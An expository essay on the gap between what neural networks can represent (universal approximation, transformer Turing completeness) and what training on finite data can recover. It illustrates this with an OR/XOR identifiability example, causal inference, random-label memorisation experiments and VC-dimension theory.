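# Universal approximation and learnability: what a neural network can represent and what training can recover

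## Representing, identifying and learning a function

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or a patient's test results, multiplies and adds them in layers, applies a simple nonlinear operation between layers, and outputs other numbers. Changing the weights changes the function. The model class of a network design is the set of all functions it can compute as the weights vary, and its expressivity describes which functions that set contains or comes arbitrarily close to. In 1989 mathematicians proved that even networks with a single layer of intermediate units can come arbitrarily close to every continuous function on a bounded region if the layer is wide enough, a property called universal approximation.

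In practice, a training procedure adjusts the weights until the network fits a collection of examples. A proof that good weights exist doesn't show that training will find them, or even that good weights will fit the examples better than bad ones. Lecturers tend to warn their students about this. Hutter, in *Universality of Neural Networks*, calls representation "necessary but not sufficient for learnability". Sutherland (2025), in *Universal Approximation*, points out that decision trees, a much simpler method, are universal too, though people seldom claim that decision trees can do anything. Sutherland answers "Maybe not" both to whether a learner with such a rich model class does well on new examples and to whether gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, comes near the best fit.

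### Three rows of a truth table

Suppose the task is to learn a function f of two inputs, each either 0 or 1. The examples show that f(0,0) = 0, f(0,1) = 1 and f(1,0) = 1. The input (1,1) never occurs. These examples fit both OR, which is 1 when at least one input is 1, and XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

One small network design can represent both. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, give a network for XOR with two hidden units, that is, units between the input and the output. Each hidden unit adds up its inputs and a constant, then applies the rectified linear function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

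h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ + v·h₂, with v = −2

With v = −1 instead of −2, the same network computes OR. The textbook also applies a ReLU to the output, which doesn't change the result for OR or XOR.

| Input | Occurs in the data? | h₁ | h₂ | OR (v = −1) | XOR (v = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
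| (1,1) | no | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Because v multiplies zero on every input that occurs, any value of v fits the data perfectly, whether −1, −2 or 500. A million more examples from the same source would not help determine v, because they would only repeat the first three rows.

What training does with v follows from a few standard definitions. The examples come from a probability distribution over inputs and answers, the training distribution, which here puts some probability on each of three rows and none on the fourth. A loss function ℓ measures how bad a prediction is, for instance by the squared difference between the prediction and the right answer. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, distinguish the expected loss, which is the mean of ℓ over the whole training distribution and is what one would like to make small, from the average loss on the n examples in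 hand, which is what one can compute:

L(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Lₙ(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Gradient descent reduces the average loss in small steps. For each weight w it computes the slope ∂Lₙ/∂w, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises, and moves the weight a little the other way: w ← w − η·∂Lₙ/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. (Stochastic gradient descent does the same with one example, or a handful, at a time.) With squared loss and the other weights at the values above, the slope for v is

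∂Lₙ/∂v = (2/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)·h₂(xᵢ) = 0,

because h₂ is zero on every example. So v stays exactly where it started. A network that began with v = −1 ends up as OR, one that began with −2 ends up as XOR, and one that began with a random value, as networks usually do, almost certainly ends up as neither.

Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to prefer one function over others that fit the data equally well. Here it is only a starting value, but it can be systematic. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, consider three voters who each vote +1 or −1, with the majority as the function to learn, and training data in which voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1. Many formulas fit such data. Abbe and colleagues prove for some simple architectures, and find in experiments with one kind of transformer (the network design behind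 today's language models), that training tends towards the fitting formula with the least weight on products of many variables. Here that formula is (x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2. It is correct on all the training data, but when voters 1 and 2 both vote −1 and voter 3 votes +1, it gives +1 instead of the majority's −1. On the OR/XOR data, the same preference would pick x₁ + x₂, which equals 2 at the missing input and so matches neither OR nor XOR.

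The same thing happens beyond tiny examples. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found it in a transformer trained on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. No such string begins with "abaa", so that prompt has probability zero in training, and the loss does not depend on how the model continues it. After ordinary training, the model's continuations of such prompts still brought the a's and b's to equal numbers 43.7 per cent of the time. Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more models, one pushed towards this equal-numbers rule and one pushed away from it. The three models differed widely in how often they kept to the rule, but all reached the same minimal loss on test data, so a test set drawn from the training distribution could not have distinguished them.

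### Shalizi's list

"Can the network learn this function?" is therefore several questions run together. The statistician Cosma Shalizi separates them in *Expressive Power vs. Learnability* (2024), a short page in his online notebooks. In his order, lightly reworded, the things one might mean are these:

1. The model class contains the function exactly.
2. The model class contains functions arbitrarily close to it. Universal approximation belongs here.
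3. When the function is the true one, it is the only member of the class with the lowest expected loss. Statisticians call this Fisher consistency.
4. No member of the class attains the lowest expected loss, but any sequence of members whose loss approaches that limit also approaches the true function.
5. As examples accumulate, the functions with the lowest average loss converge on the true function. This is consistency.
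6. Some algorithm produces estimates that converge on the true function.
7. Some tractable algorithm does, meaning one that finishes in feasible time.
8. Gradient descent, or whichever variant of it nearly everyone uses, does.

The first two items are pure mathematics about sets of functions. The third introduces probability, the fifth finite data, and the sixth computation. Items before the sixth take the best-fitting function, denoted by "argmin", as given and don't address how to compute it.

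XOR passes items 1 and 2 in the example above and fails item 3, because OR has the same expected loss, namely zero. That failure carries down the rest of the list. Any learning procedure receives the same examples whether the truth is OR or XOR, so a procedure that converges on OR when OR is true will converge on OR when XOR is true. (There is a cheap way round this. A program that prints XOR whatever the data "learns" XOR every time. Items 5 to 8 have real content only when the learner must succeed on each of several possible targets, and with OR and XOR both possible, no learner can.)

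This obstacle is easy to miss because the better-known ways of dividing up the subject omit it. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, a 2016 paper on the physics of neural networks, lists expressibility, efficiency (how many units and weights an approximation needs) and learnability, meaning how rapidly a network can learn good parameters. Bottou and Bousquet split a learner's excess loss into three parts: approximation error, because the best function may lie outside the model class; estimation error, because the examples are finite; and optimisation error, because the algorithm stops before reaching the best fit. For simplicity, they assume that the best function is unique. In the OR/XOR example, all three errors are zero, but the answer at (1,1) can still be wrong.

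### Three questions about any learner

Once the model class is rich enough, Shalizi's remaining items reduce to whether the data determine the answer, whether there are enough data, and whether the algorithm can find the answer.

A quantity is identifiable if every model that fits the full data distribution and the stated assumptions gives it the same value. In the example, f(0,1) is identifiable and f(1,1) is not. More examples from the same distribution would not change this, because the definition already grants the learner the whole distribution. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) ranks learning problems by the quality of the feedback they offer and puts this situation at the bottom, with the remark "No data helps." Data from outside the distribution could help, since one example at (1,1) would determine f(1,1). An assumption could also determine it. If f takes only the values 0 and 1,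 and switching an input from 0 to 1 never lowers it, then f(1,1) must be 1 and the function is OR. The original data cannot show whether that assumption is true.

Whether there is enough data depends on sample complexity, the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. Suppose (1,1) now appears once in a thousand draws on average. The full distribution still determines the answer, but a learner with 1,000 examples has a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never seeing this decisive input. With 10,000 examples, the chance falls to about one in 22,000. More data solves this problem, but the amount needed depends on the size of the task. A function of 30 binary inputs has a truth table of more than a billion rows, and a learner with no inductive bias has to see every row. In practice, a rare input can be hard to distinguish from one that never occurs. Reizinger and colleagues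 show that a language model can be arbitrarily close to the true distribution and still lack one of its properties, if that property appears only in sufficiently improbable text.

Trainability is whether the training algorithm finds a good solution in feasible time. It can fail even if the training data contain all four rows of XOR, for example when both hidden units start at ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3). The sum inside is negative on every row, so both units output zero, and small changes to their weights leave them at zero. The loss therefore has zero slope in every parameter except the constant added to the output. Gradient descent moves that constant to ½, the mean of the four answers, and stops. The network then outputs ½ for every row, although the data determine the function and some weights compute it exactly. Starting with hidden units that respond to some of the inputs can avoid this failure,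 so it comes from the algorithm and its starting point. Other algorithms also have limits. Sutherland notes that finding the weights with the lowest squared loss is NP-hard even for a single ReLU unit, which means that no known method is fast on every instance. This is the gap between items 6 and 7 on Shalizi's list. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) proves that networks exist whose outputs have prescribed numbers of holes, but with the caveat that gradient descent may not consistently reach them.

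Learnability, in the full sense, is the recovery of the target from finite data, and it takes a yes to all three questions.

### Seeing, acting and what would have happened

Causal questions are the hardest test of the first question, because they usually concern a distribution other than the one the examples came from. The standard way to formalize them is with a structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines such a model as the variables of interest, some background variables with a probability distribution, and one equation for each variable of interest, which computes its value from other variables of interest and the background variables.

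The simplest example is a game with two dice, U₁ and U₂, in which the players see only the sum X = U₁ + U₂ and the difference Y = U₁ − U₂. If the players see a sum of 2, they know that both dice show 1, so P(Y=0 | X=2) = 1. If someone instead announces "2" as the sum whatever the dice show, that is an intervention, written do(X=2). It replaces the equation for X with the constant 2, so the dice no longer affect X, and leaves every other equation unchanged. The difference is therefore zero with its usual probability, P(Y=0 | do(X=2)) = 1/6.

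The gap matters more in medicine. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant patients show a certain symptom, and most of them do. Doctors mostly prescribe a drug to patients with the symptom. All resistant patients survive with the drug, and all other patients die. Without it, 70 per cent of resistant patients and 30 per cent of the others survive. In the records, 74 per cent of those who took the drug survived, against 32 per cent of those who did not, so the drug appears very effective. Yet if everyone took it, only 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if no one did. The records are misleading because the people who got the drug were mostly resistant. Resistance is a confounder, a common cause of two variables (here treatment and survival), and, as often happens, nobody recorded it.

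A causal diagram shows the structure of such a model without its numbers. In *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang and Bareinboim draw an arrow from each variable to those whose equations use it, and a dashed two-headed arrow between two variables that share an unobserved cause. In the drug example, arrows run from symptom to treatment and from treatment to survival, and a dashed two-headed arrow between symptom and survival represents the unrecorded resistance.

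Causal questions come at three levels, which researchers name after the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

| Level | Question about the drug | Notation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What we see | Of those who took it, what share survived? | P(Y=1 \| X=1) | 0.74 |
| What happens if we act | If doctors gave it to everyone, what share would survive? | P(Y=1 \| do(X=1)) | 0.25 |
| What would have happened otherwise | Of those who went without it and died, what share would it have saved? | P(Y_{X=1}=1 \| X=0, Y=0) | 0.02 |

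A randomised trial can answer the question about acting, but no trial can directly answer the last question, because the patients it concerns are dead. Someone who knows all the equations can compute every entry in the table. Outside parts of physics and chemistry, people rarely know all the equations; they have data from the first row instead.

A network trained on such data is in much the same position as the learner with three rows of a truth table. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) prove that networks can represent any structural causal model with finitely many discrete variables and no causal loops, at all three levels. They also prove that a perfect fit to observational data almost never determines the answers at the upper two. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) say that the field needs assumptions beyond those of purely associational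 analysis. A causal diagram is a common way to write down such assumptions, and each arrow it omits is a claim about the world that needs justification.

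## The 1989 approximation theorems

The second item on Shalizi's list, a model class that comes arbitrarily close to the target, is the one that mathematicians settled for neural networks in 1989. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied networks with a single hidden layer, which compute sums of the form

G(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), with j running from 1 to N.

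The input x is a point in the d-dimensional unit cube, meaning a list of d numbers between 0 and 1. Each of the N hidden units takes a weighted sum wⱼ·x of the inputs, adds a constant bⱼ and applies the activation function σ. The network's output G(x) is the sum of the hidden units' outputs, each multiplied by a weight aⱼ. Cybenko allowed σ to be any continuous sigmoid, which he defined as a function that tends to 0 as its input goes to −∞ and to 1 as its input goes to +∞. He proved that for any continuous function f on the cube and any margin of error ε > 0, some choice of N, aⱼ, wⱼ and bⱼ makes |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point of the cube.

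The proof is by contradiction. If the networks could not approximate every continuous function arbitrarily well, a standard theorem of functional analysis would give a nonzero weighting of the points of the cube, with positive and negative weights allowed, under which every possible hidden unit averages to zero. Cybenko shows that only the all-zero weighting does this. The argument is short and elegant, but it proves that a suitable network exists without giving the network's weights.

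Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, independently reached the same conclusion for any σ that rises from 0 to 1 without ever falling, even if it jumps. They also covered nearly every discontinuous function in a weaker sense, which allows the network to be badly wrong on a set of inputs that has small probability under a given distribution. By this measure, two functions that differ only on inputs of probability zero count as the same function. OR and XOR are therefore the same function on the three-row data, and the theorem does not constrain the network's output on the missing fourth input, the only one where they differ.

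Later work loosened the conditions on σ. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, required only that σ be continuous, bounded and not constant. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, then proved that, under mild regularity conditions, networks with one hidden layer are universal if and only if σ is not a polynomial. This result covers the ReLU, which Hornik's condition excludes because it is unbounded. Polynomials fail because if σ has degree k, every hidden unit computes a polynomial of degree at most k, and so does any sum of them. With σ(z) = z², for example, every such network, however wide, differs from x³ by at least 1/4 somewhere on the interval from −1 to 1. (Deeper networks can do better, because stacking layers raises the degree.) The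 constants bⱼ are also needed in general. Without them, a network with σ = sin can compute only functions with f(−x) = −f(x), so it cannot approximate the cosine.

### A staircase made of units

With one input, anyone can build the approximating network by hand. The version in Sutherland's notes uses threshold units, which output 1 if x ≥ b and 0 otherwise. Let g be a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose output changes at most M times as fast as its input. Place thresholds at bᵢ = iε/M for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, which takes M/ε units (rounded up), and set

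f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ·1(x ≥ bᵢ), where a₀ = g(0) and aᵢ = g(bᵢ) − g(bᵢ₋₁).

At any x, only the units with thresholds at or below x are on. Their weights add up to g(b), where b is the largest of those thresholds, because the intermediate terms cancel. Since x is less than ε/M beyond b, g(x) is within ε of g(b).

For g(x) = x² on [0, 1] and ε = 0.1, the slope is never more than 2, so 20 units suffice, with thresholds at 0, 0.05, 0.10, ..., 0.95. At x = 0.52 the network outputs 0.5² = 0.25, while the true value is 0.2704. The error is largest at x = 1, where it is 0.0975. Replacing each step with σ(K(x − bᵢ)) gives a network of smooth sigmoids. A large enough K makes the sigmoids so steep that the extra error is as small as one likes, but this requires large weights.

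The output weights are differences between values of g, so whoever sets them must already know g at every threshold. The construction also covers only the interval from 0 to 1. At x = 10, all 20 units are on and the network outputs 0.9025, but x² is 100.

### The order of the quantifiers

Cybenko's theorem has the form "for every target and every ε, there is a network", so the weights can be chosen with the target already known. A user of machine learning wants a single procedure that, for every target, turns examples of the target into a network close to it. That procedure has to be fixed before the target is known. For OR and XOR, the theorem amounts to the observation that v = −1 gives OR and v = −2 gives XOR, and someone still has to specify which function is wanted.

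The width is also chosen after ε. Cybenko's theorem puts no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights, whereas a network trained in practice has a fixed number of units. The graph of a network with one input and one hidden layer of N ReLU units has at most N bends, so it cannot closely approximate a zigzag with many more. With the usual activation functions, one-hidden-layer networks are universal only when the width can grow without limit.

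A function that outputs "cat" or "dog" jumps at the boundary between them, which a continuous network cannot do. Cybenko proves that a network can still match any such classifier except on a region of arbitrarily small volume, but the proof doesn't control where that region lies. For a single closed region, a separate argument confines the errors to a thin layer around its edge. Neither result limits how often real inputs fall where the errors are, so even a layer of tiny volume could contain most of the cases that matter.

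These theorems involve no data set or training algorithm, and the original papers are mostly open about this. Cybenko writes of having "focused only on existence", and Leshno and colleagues write that their paper "does not concern learning". Hornik and colleagues conclude that when a network fails in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relationship between input and answer. (White addressed learning in a 1990 theorem about networks that grow with the sample.) The OR/XOR learner doesn't fit this list well, since it has enough units and a deterministic target, and its error at (1,1) comes from the missing row.

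By 1991, approximation results had begun to be described as results about learning. In his summary, Hornik writes of continuous mappings that "can be learned uniformly", and in the introduction he credits multilayer networks with the potential of being "universal learning machines". But the theorems in that paper, like the earlier ones, are about approximation. Hornik does warn at the end that the activation functions they cover will not all perform equally well in specific learning problems.

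### How many units it takes

The staircase extends to more inputs if one divides the cube into small cells and gives the network a constant value on each. Units in a first hidden layer check whether each coordinate lies in the right range, and a unit in a second layer switches on when all the checks for its cell succeed. Suppose the output changes by no more than the largest change in any input. For an error of 0.1, cells of side 0.1 will do, with the value at one corner standing for the whole cell:

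| Inputs | Cells of side 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 |
| 784 (a 28 × 28 grey image) | 10⁷⁸⁴ |

Using the value at the centre of each cell allows cells twice as wide, so 10 inputs need 5¹⁰ cells, or about ten million. The number still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and Sutherland notes that this growth is unavoidable for arbitrary continuous functions. In 1989, Cybenko strongly suspected that nearly all approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". Hornik and colleagues left the number of units open and called its growth with the number of inputs an important question that they had completely neglected.

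The grid of cells is a lookup table, so universality is not peculiar to neural networks. Polynomials have it too, since Weierstrass proved in 1885 that they come arbitrarily close to every continuous function on an interval. (This doesn't conflict with the 1993 theorem, because Weierstrass lets the degree grow, while a one-layer network with a polynomial activation has a fixed degree.) As the forum post *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* points out, universal approximation doesn't distinguish networks from polynomials, lookup tables or any other sufficiently rich model class. It therefore can't explain why networks succeed where these other methods fail. For example, nobody has built a good translator out of a lookup table over all possible sentences.

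Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, found a property that they don't all share. The idea is to give up on arbitrary continuous functions and ask how much the target oscillates. Many functions are a mixture of waves of different frequencies. Write f̂(ω) for the strength of the wave with frequency ω, and define

C = ∫ |ω|·|f̂(ω)| dω,

which is large when the function contains strong waves of high frequency. Barron proved that for any such function with finite C, some network with N sigmoid units has a mean squared error of at most

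(2rC)²/N

on a ball of radius r, for any probability distribution over the inputs in the ball. The number of inputs d does not appear in this formula. The reason resembles the reason why an opinion poll of a thousand people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. The target is an average over a huge population of possible units, and a random sample of N from the right population comes close to the average. (The right population depends on the target, so once again the target comes first.)

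With r = C = 1, a mean squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of 0.1, requires at most 400 units for any number of inputs. Barron compared this with methods that choose their N building blocks in advance and adjust only the weights of the final sum, as with polynomials of a given degree. The worst-case squared error of these methods over the same class of functions cannot shrink faster than about (1/N)^(2/d). For 10 inputs, ignoring constant factors, an error of 0.01 then requires 10¹⁰ building blocks, the same as the grid. So adjustable units have an advantage over fixed ones, at least for functions with moderate C.

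The bound can still depend heavily on d through C. If C doubles with every added input and reaches 2¹⁰ at 10 inputs, the bound gives about 420 million units. How often this happens is less clear than some summaries suggest. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* states without qualification that C grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Barron says only that it often can, and he gives many examples in which C grows in proportion to d or its square root, along with rules for combining such functions into others. Functions in science and engineering are often built this way, which is some reason to hope that C is small, but it doesn't prove that C is small for a given task.

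Barron also brought in the data. For a network fitted to n examples, the bound on the total error is a constant times

C²/N + (N·d/n)·log n.

More units reduce the first term, the approximation error, but increase the second, which comes from having only finitely many examples. The best compromise is for N to grow roughly as the square root of n. This answers the question about the amount of data for this class of functions, assuming one can find the best-fitting network. Barron could reduce that search to adding one unit at a time, but knew of no algorithm that provably gives accurate estimates in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. The computation time might therefore still grow exponentially with the number of inputs, even though the number of units no longer had to.

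### Transformers and Turing machines

The 1989 theorems concern networks that take a fixed list of numbers. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text represented as lists of numbers. Its attention layers combine information from different tokens, and its feed-forward layers process each token separately, with the same weights for all. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, proved that transformers are universal, which wasn't obvious for a design with so much sharing.

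Yun and colleagues' key step is to show that a stack of attention layers can give each token a value that depends on the entire sequence. This matters because an arbitrary function may require different outputs for the same token in different sequences, such as "I" in "I am happy" and "I am Bob". Feed-forward layers can then turn each value into the required output. The layers can be very narrow, with two attention heads of size one and four hidden units, but the proof uses a great many of them. It relies on a grid again, and with spacing δ and d numbers per token, its attention part has δ⁻ᵈ + 1 layers, or about ten billion for δ = 0.1 and d = 10. The theorem also assumes sequences of a fixed length, inputs in a bounded region and adjustable codes for each token's position. It guarantees a small error on average over the region, but not necessarily at every point.

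For language models, which handle texts of varying length, people usually appeal to a different property, Turing completeness. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite list of rules and an unlimited tape for memory, and it can carry out any algorithm. A kind of system is Turing-complete if, for any function an algorithm can compute, a single system of that kind computes it on inputs of every length. Yun and colleagues note that neither property implies the other, since universal approximation concerns continuous functions and Turing completeness concerns strings of symbols.

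*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reviews proofs by several groups that transformers are Turing-complete under various assumptions. Pérez and colleagues had a transformer output one token for each step of the Turing machine, recording its state, what it writes and how it moves. Bhattamishra and colleagues stored the machine's memory in the digits of the network's internal numbers, so the precision of those numbers has to grow with the memory. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) keeps the precision fixed, but its construction needs a context window (the text the model can read at once) that grows with the memory the task requires.

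Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management*, object that a deployed model has a fixed window and fixed precision. If either has to grow with the input, they argue, the proof describes a family of models, one for each input length, and Turing completeness requires a single system for all lengths. Every one of the proofs they class as scaling the transformer lets the window grow in some way. Cui, Wei and He instead hold the transformer fixed and ask what happens when the text outgrows the window. The answer depends on the software around the model:

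| What the software does | What the whole system can compute |
|---|---|
| Replaces older text with a short summary | Only what a machine with a fixed amount of memory can |
| Feeds in the front of a queue of tokens and adds each new token to the back | What a machine with memory proportional to the input can |
| Lets the model read and write an external memory | Anything a Turing machine can |

The limit in the top row is real. To check whether a long string is a palindrome, a system that reads it once has to remember the first half. A summary of limited length can take only finitely many values, so if the strings are long enough, two different first halves will get the same summary, and the system can't tell which second half is correct. The bottom row is weak evidence about transformers because if the software can run Python programs, the whole system is Turing-complete whatever the transformer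 does.

None of this settles whether a model can learn the solution, as Cui, Wei and He stress. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) separates what a model can represent from what training can find. It proves that agents with a memory are Turing-complete even when their transformers have finite precision. For transformers on their own, with a limited chain of thought (the intermediate text a model writes before answering), it proves that random training has zero probability of producing one with the required power.

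### Arguments from universality

People often cite the 1989 theorems in arguments about what AI can do. For example, *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory of language models, presents universal approximation as the mathematical assurance that networks could represent any continuous function, and ChatGPT, 33 years later, as "the definitive proof of that potential". But the theorem had already been proved, and it would still be true if ChatGPT had failed. ChatGPT's success is evidence that a particular training method, with a particular body of text, found useful weights in a network of practical size, which the theorem does not guarantee.

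Hornik and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion in 1989, when they wrote that the successes of networks up to then were "not just flukes" but reflected their universal approximation capabilities. They were partly right, because if networks could represent only a narrow class of functions, their successes might have come from a lucky choice of problems, and the theorem rules that out. But it doesn't explain the successes, since polynomials have the same capability and had been less successful.

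The theorems disprove any claim that no neural network, of any size, could approximate a particular continuous function on a bounded region. Sutherland gives the example of predicting the next bit of a very smart person's reply to a text of at most 128,000 bytes. Some network closely approximates that function, but the theorems don't imply that the network is small enough to build, or that training on any available data would produce it.

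The safest inference runs in the other direction: if a function lies outside the model class, no training will find it. Consider a single threshold unit with no hidden layer, which outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0 and 0 otherwise. To compute XOR it would have to satisfy

b ≤ 0, w₁ + b > 0, w₂ + b > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the other two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No weights satisfy both, so no training algorithm could find them, however many times it saw all four rows of the truth table. This conclusion holds only for this design. Two hidden units are enough for XOR, and an external memory is enough for palindromes, so a proof that one design cannot do something is often a guide to what to add.

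A network can match every example without having learned the correct function. Hornik and colleagues proved that a network with n hidden units can reproduce any n examples exactly, whatever their answers, as long as no input occurs twice. A network with a thousand hidden units could therefore have fitted a thousand examples just as perfectly if the answers had been different, so its perfect fit is not in itself evidence that it has found the rule behind them.

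## Random labels and the limits of finite data

Hornik and colleagues proved only that weights for an exact fit exist. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, found that ordinary training reaches such weights, even when the examples contain nothing to learn. They took CIFAR10, a collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, and gave every training photograph a new label drawn at random from the ten. This destroyed any connection between photographs and labels. They expected training to stall, or at least to slow down a great deal. Instead, with the same settings as for the true labels, several image classifiers learned the random labels almost perfectly:

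| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks did no better on the test photographs than guessing, which gives 10 per cent, so they had memorised their training sets without learning anything that applied to new photographs. The same happened on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network reached 95.20 per cent accuracy on random training labels but 0.11 per cent on test photographs, where guessing gives 0.1 per cent. Training on random labels took longer than training on true ones, but only by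 a small constant factor. Networks could even fit labels attached to images of pure noise.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that memorising takes surprisingly few weights. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and 2n + d weights can fit any n different examples with d inputs each. The construction first takes a weighted sum of each example's inputs, with weights that give every example a different number. It then gives each example a unit that switches on just before that example's number. If three examples have the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and the units switch on at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the output is

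w₁·ReLU(x − 0.5) + w₂·ReLU(x − 1.5) + w₃·ReLU(x − 2.5).

Only the first unit is on at input 1, so w₁ can fit the first answer, w₂ can then correct the second, and w₃ can correct the third. For the answers 1, 0, 1, the weights are 2, −6 and 10. For CIFAR10, cropped as in the experiment, the formula gives 102,352 weights, less than a tenth as many as in the smallest network in the table.

The network, photographs, number of examples and training algorithm can't by themselves explain why a network does well on new photographs. The two runs of small Inception had all of these in common and differed only in their labels, yet accuracy on new photographs was 85.75 per cent with true labels and 9.78 per cent with random ones. Regularisation, a family of techniques that discourage complicated fits, doesn't explain the high accuracy either. The figures in the table are without it, and adding two common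 forms of it raised small Inception's accuracy on true labels only to 89.05 per cent.

But the experiment did not show that networks trained on real labels merely memorise them. Small Inception, trained on real labels, classified most new photographs correctly, which it could not have done by memorisation alone. Even training on random labels can teach a network something about the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that such training sometimes helps and sometimes hurts when the network later learns a new task.

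### What a guarantee requires

Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account of learning from samples, explains a model's success on new examples by limits on the class of functions it can represent. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them 0 or 1, it contains a function that produces that labelling. Its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, a threshold unit with two inputs divides the plane with a straight line. It shatters the corners of a triangle, since a line can separate any corner from the other two. It does not shatter the corners of a square, because no line can produce the XOR labelling, which gives one pair of opposite corners 0 and the other pair 1. No other set of four points can be shattered either, so the unit's VC dimension is 3.

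Counting weights is not enough to find the VC dimension. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the example of the functions sin(αx), which have one adjustable constant and infinite VC dimension. Setting α = 1011π gives the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 the signs minus, plus and minus, because those are the signs of sin(101.1π), sin(10.11π) and sin(1.011π). A similar choice of α works for any signs and any number of points in this sequence.

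The central theorem of the field is that if a class of functions has finite VC dimension, some number of examples is enough to bring the training error of every function in the class within a chosen tolerance of its true error, say 5 percentage points, with a chosen probability, say 95 per cent, whatever distribution the examples come from. No number of examples is enough to guarantee this for every distribution if the VC dimension is infinite.

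Suppose that a class shatters some set of 2,000 points, each labelled by a coin toss, and that a learner receives 1,000 examples drawn from them at random. The learner sees at most half the points, and its predictions on the rest are right half the time on average. Its overall error therefore averages at least 25 per cent, even though some function in the class makes no errors. If the class has infinite VC dimension, the same argument applies to any sample size.

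A network with a fixed number of ReLU units has a finite VC dimension, but that dimension can be very large. The random-label results suggest that, for the networks in the table, it is at least comparable to the number of training photographs. Fitting one random labelling does not prove that a network can fit every labelling, but a network that could fit only a small fraction of them would probably have failed. With a VC dimension that large, the guarantee for 50,000 examples is too weak to be useful.

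The random-label experiment refuted the explanation that these networks succeed because their model class is small. It did not refute the classical theory, as some accounts claim. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that it couldn't, because the theory consists of theorems whose conditions the networks don't meet. Low capacity is necessary for a strong guarantee over all distributions, but not for success on one distribution, such as photographs of frogs and trucks with their correct labels.

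### A million inputs and a thousand examples

The no-free-lunch theorems show how strongly learning depends on the distribution. Suppose each input is a string of 20 bits and its label is 0 or 1. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs, and therefore 2 to the power 1,048,576 possible labellings. If a learner receives the correct labels of 1,000 different inputs, 1,047,576 inputs remain unseen, and 2 to the power 1,047,576 labellings agree with all the examples.

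For any unseen input, we can group the 0/1 labellings that agree with the training examples into pairs that differ only on that input. The learner receives the same examples either way, so it makes the same prediction, which is right for one labelling in the pair and wrong for the other. Averaged over all these labellings, its accuracy on that input is exactly 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin. This is true of every learner, whether it is a transformer, a decision tree or a rule that always answers 0.

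With so many unseen inputs, a learner's accuracy on them is very close to the average of one half for almost every labelling. Any given learner reaches at least 51 per cent on fewer than one labelling in 10⁹⁰.

Unlike in the OR/XOR example, enough examples would reveal every label here, as long as every 20-bit input has a nonzero probability of occurring. But a thousand examples give information about the other labels only if the labels are related, and they are independent when all labellings are equally likely.

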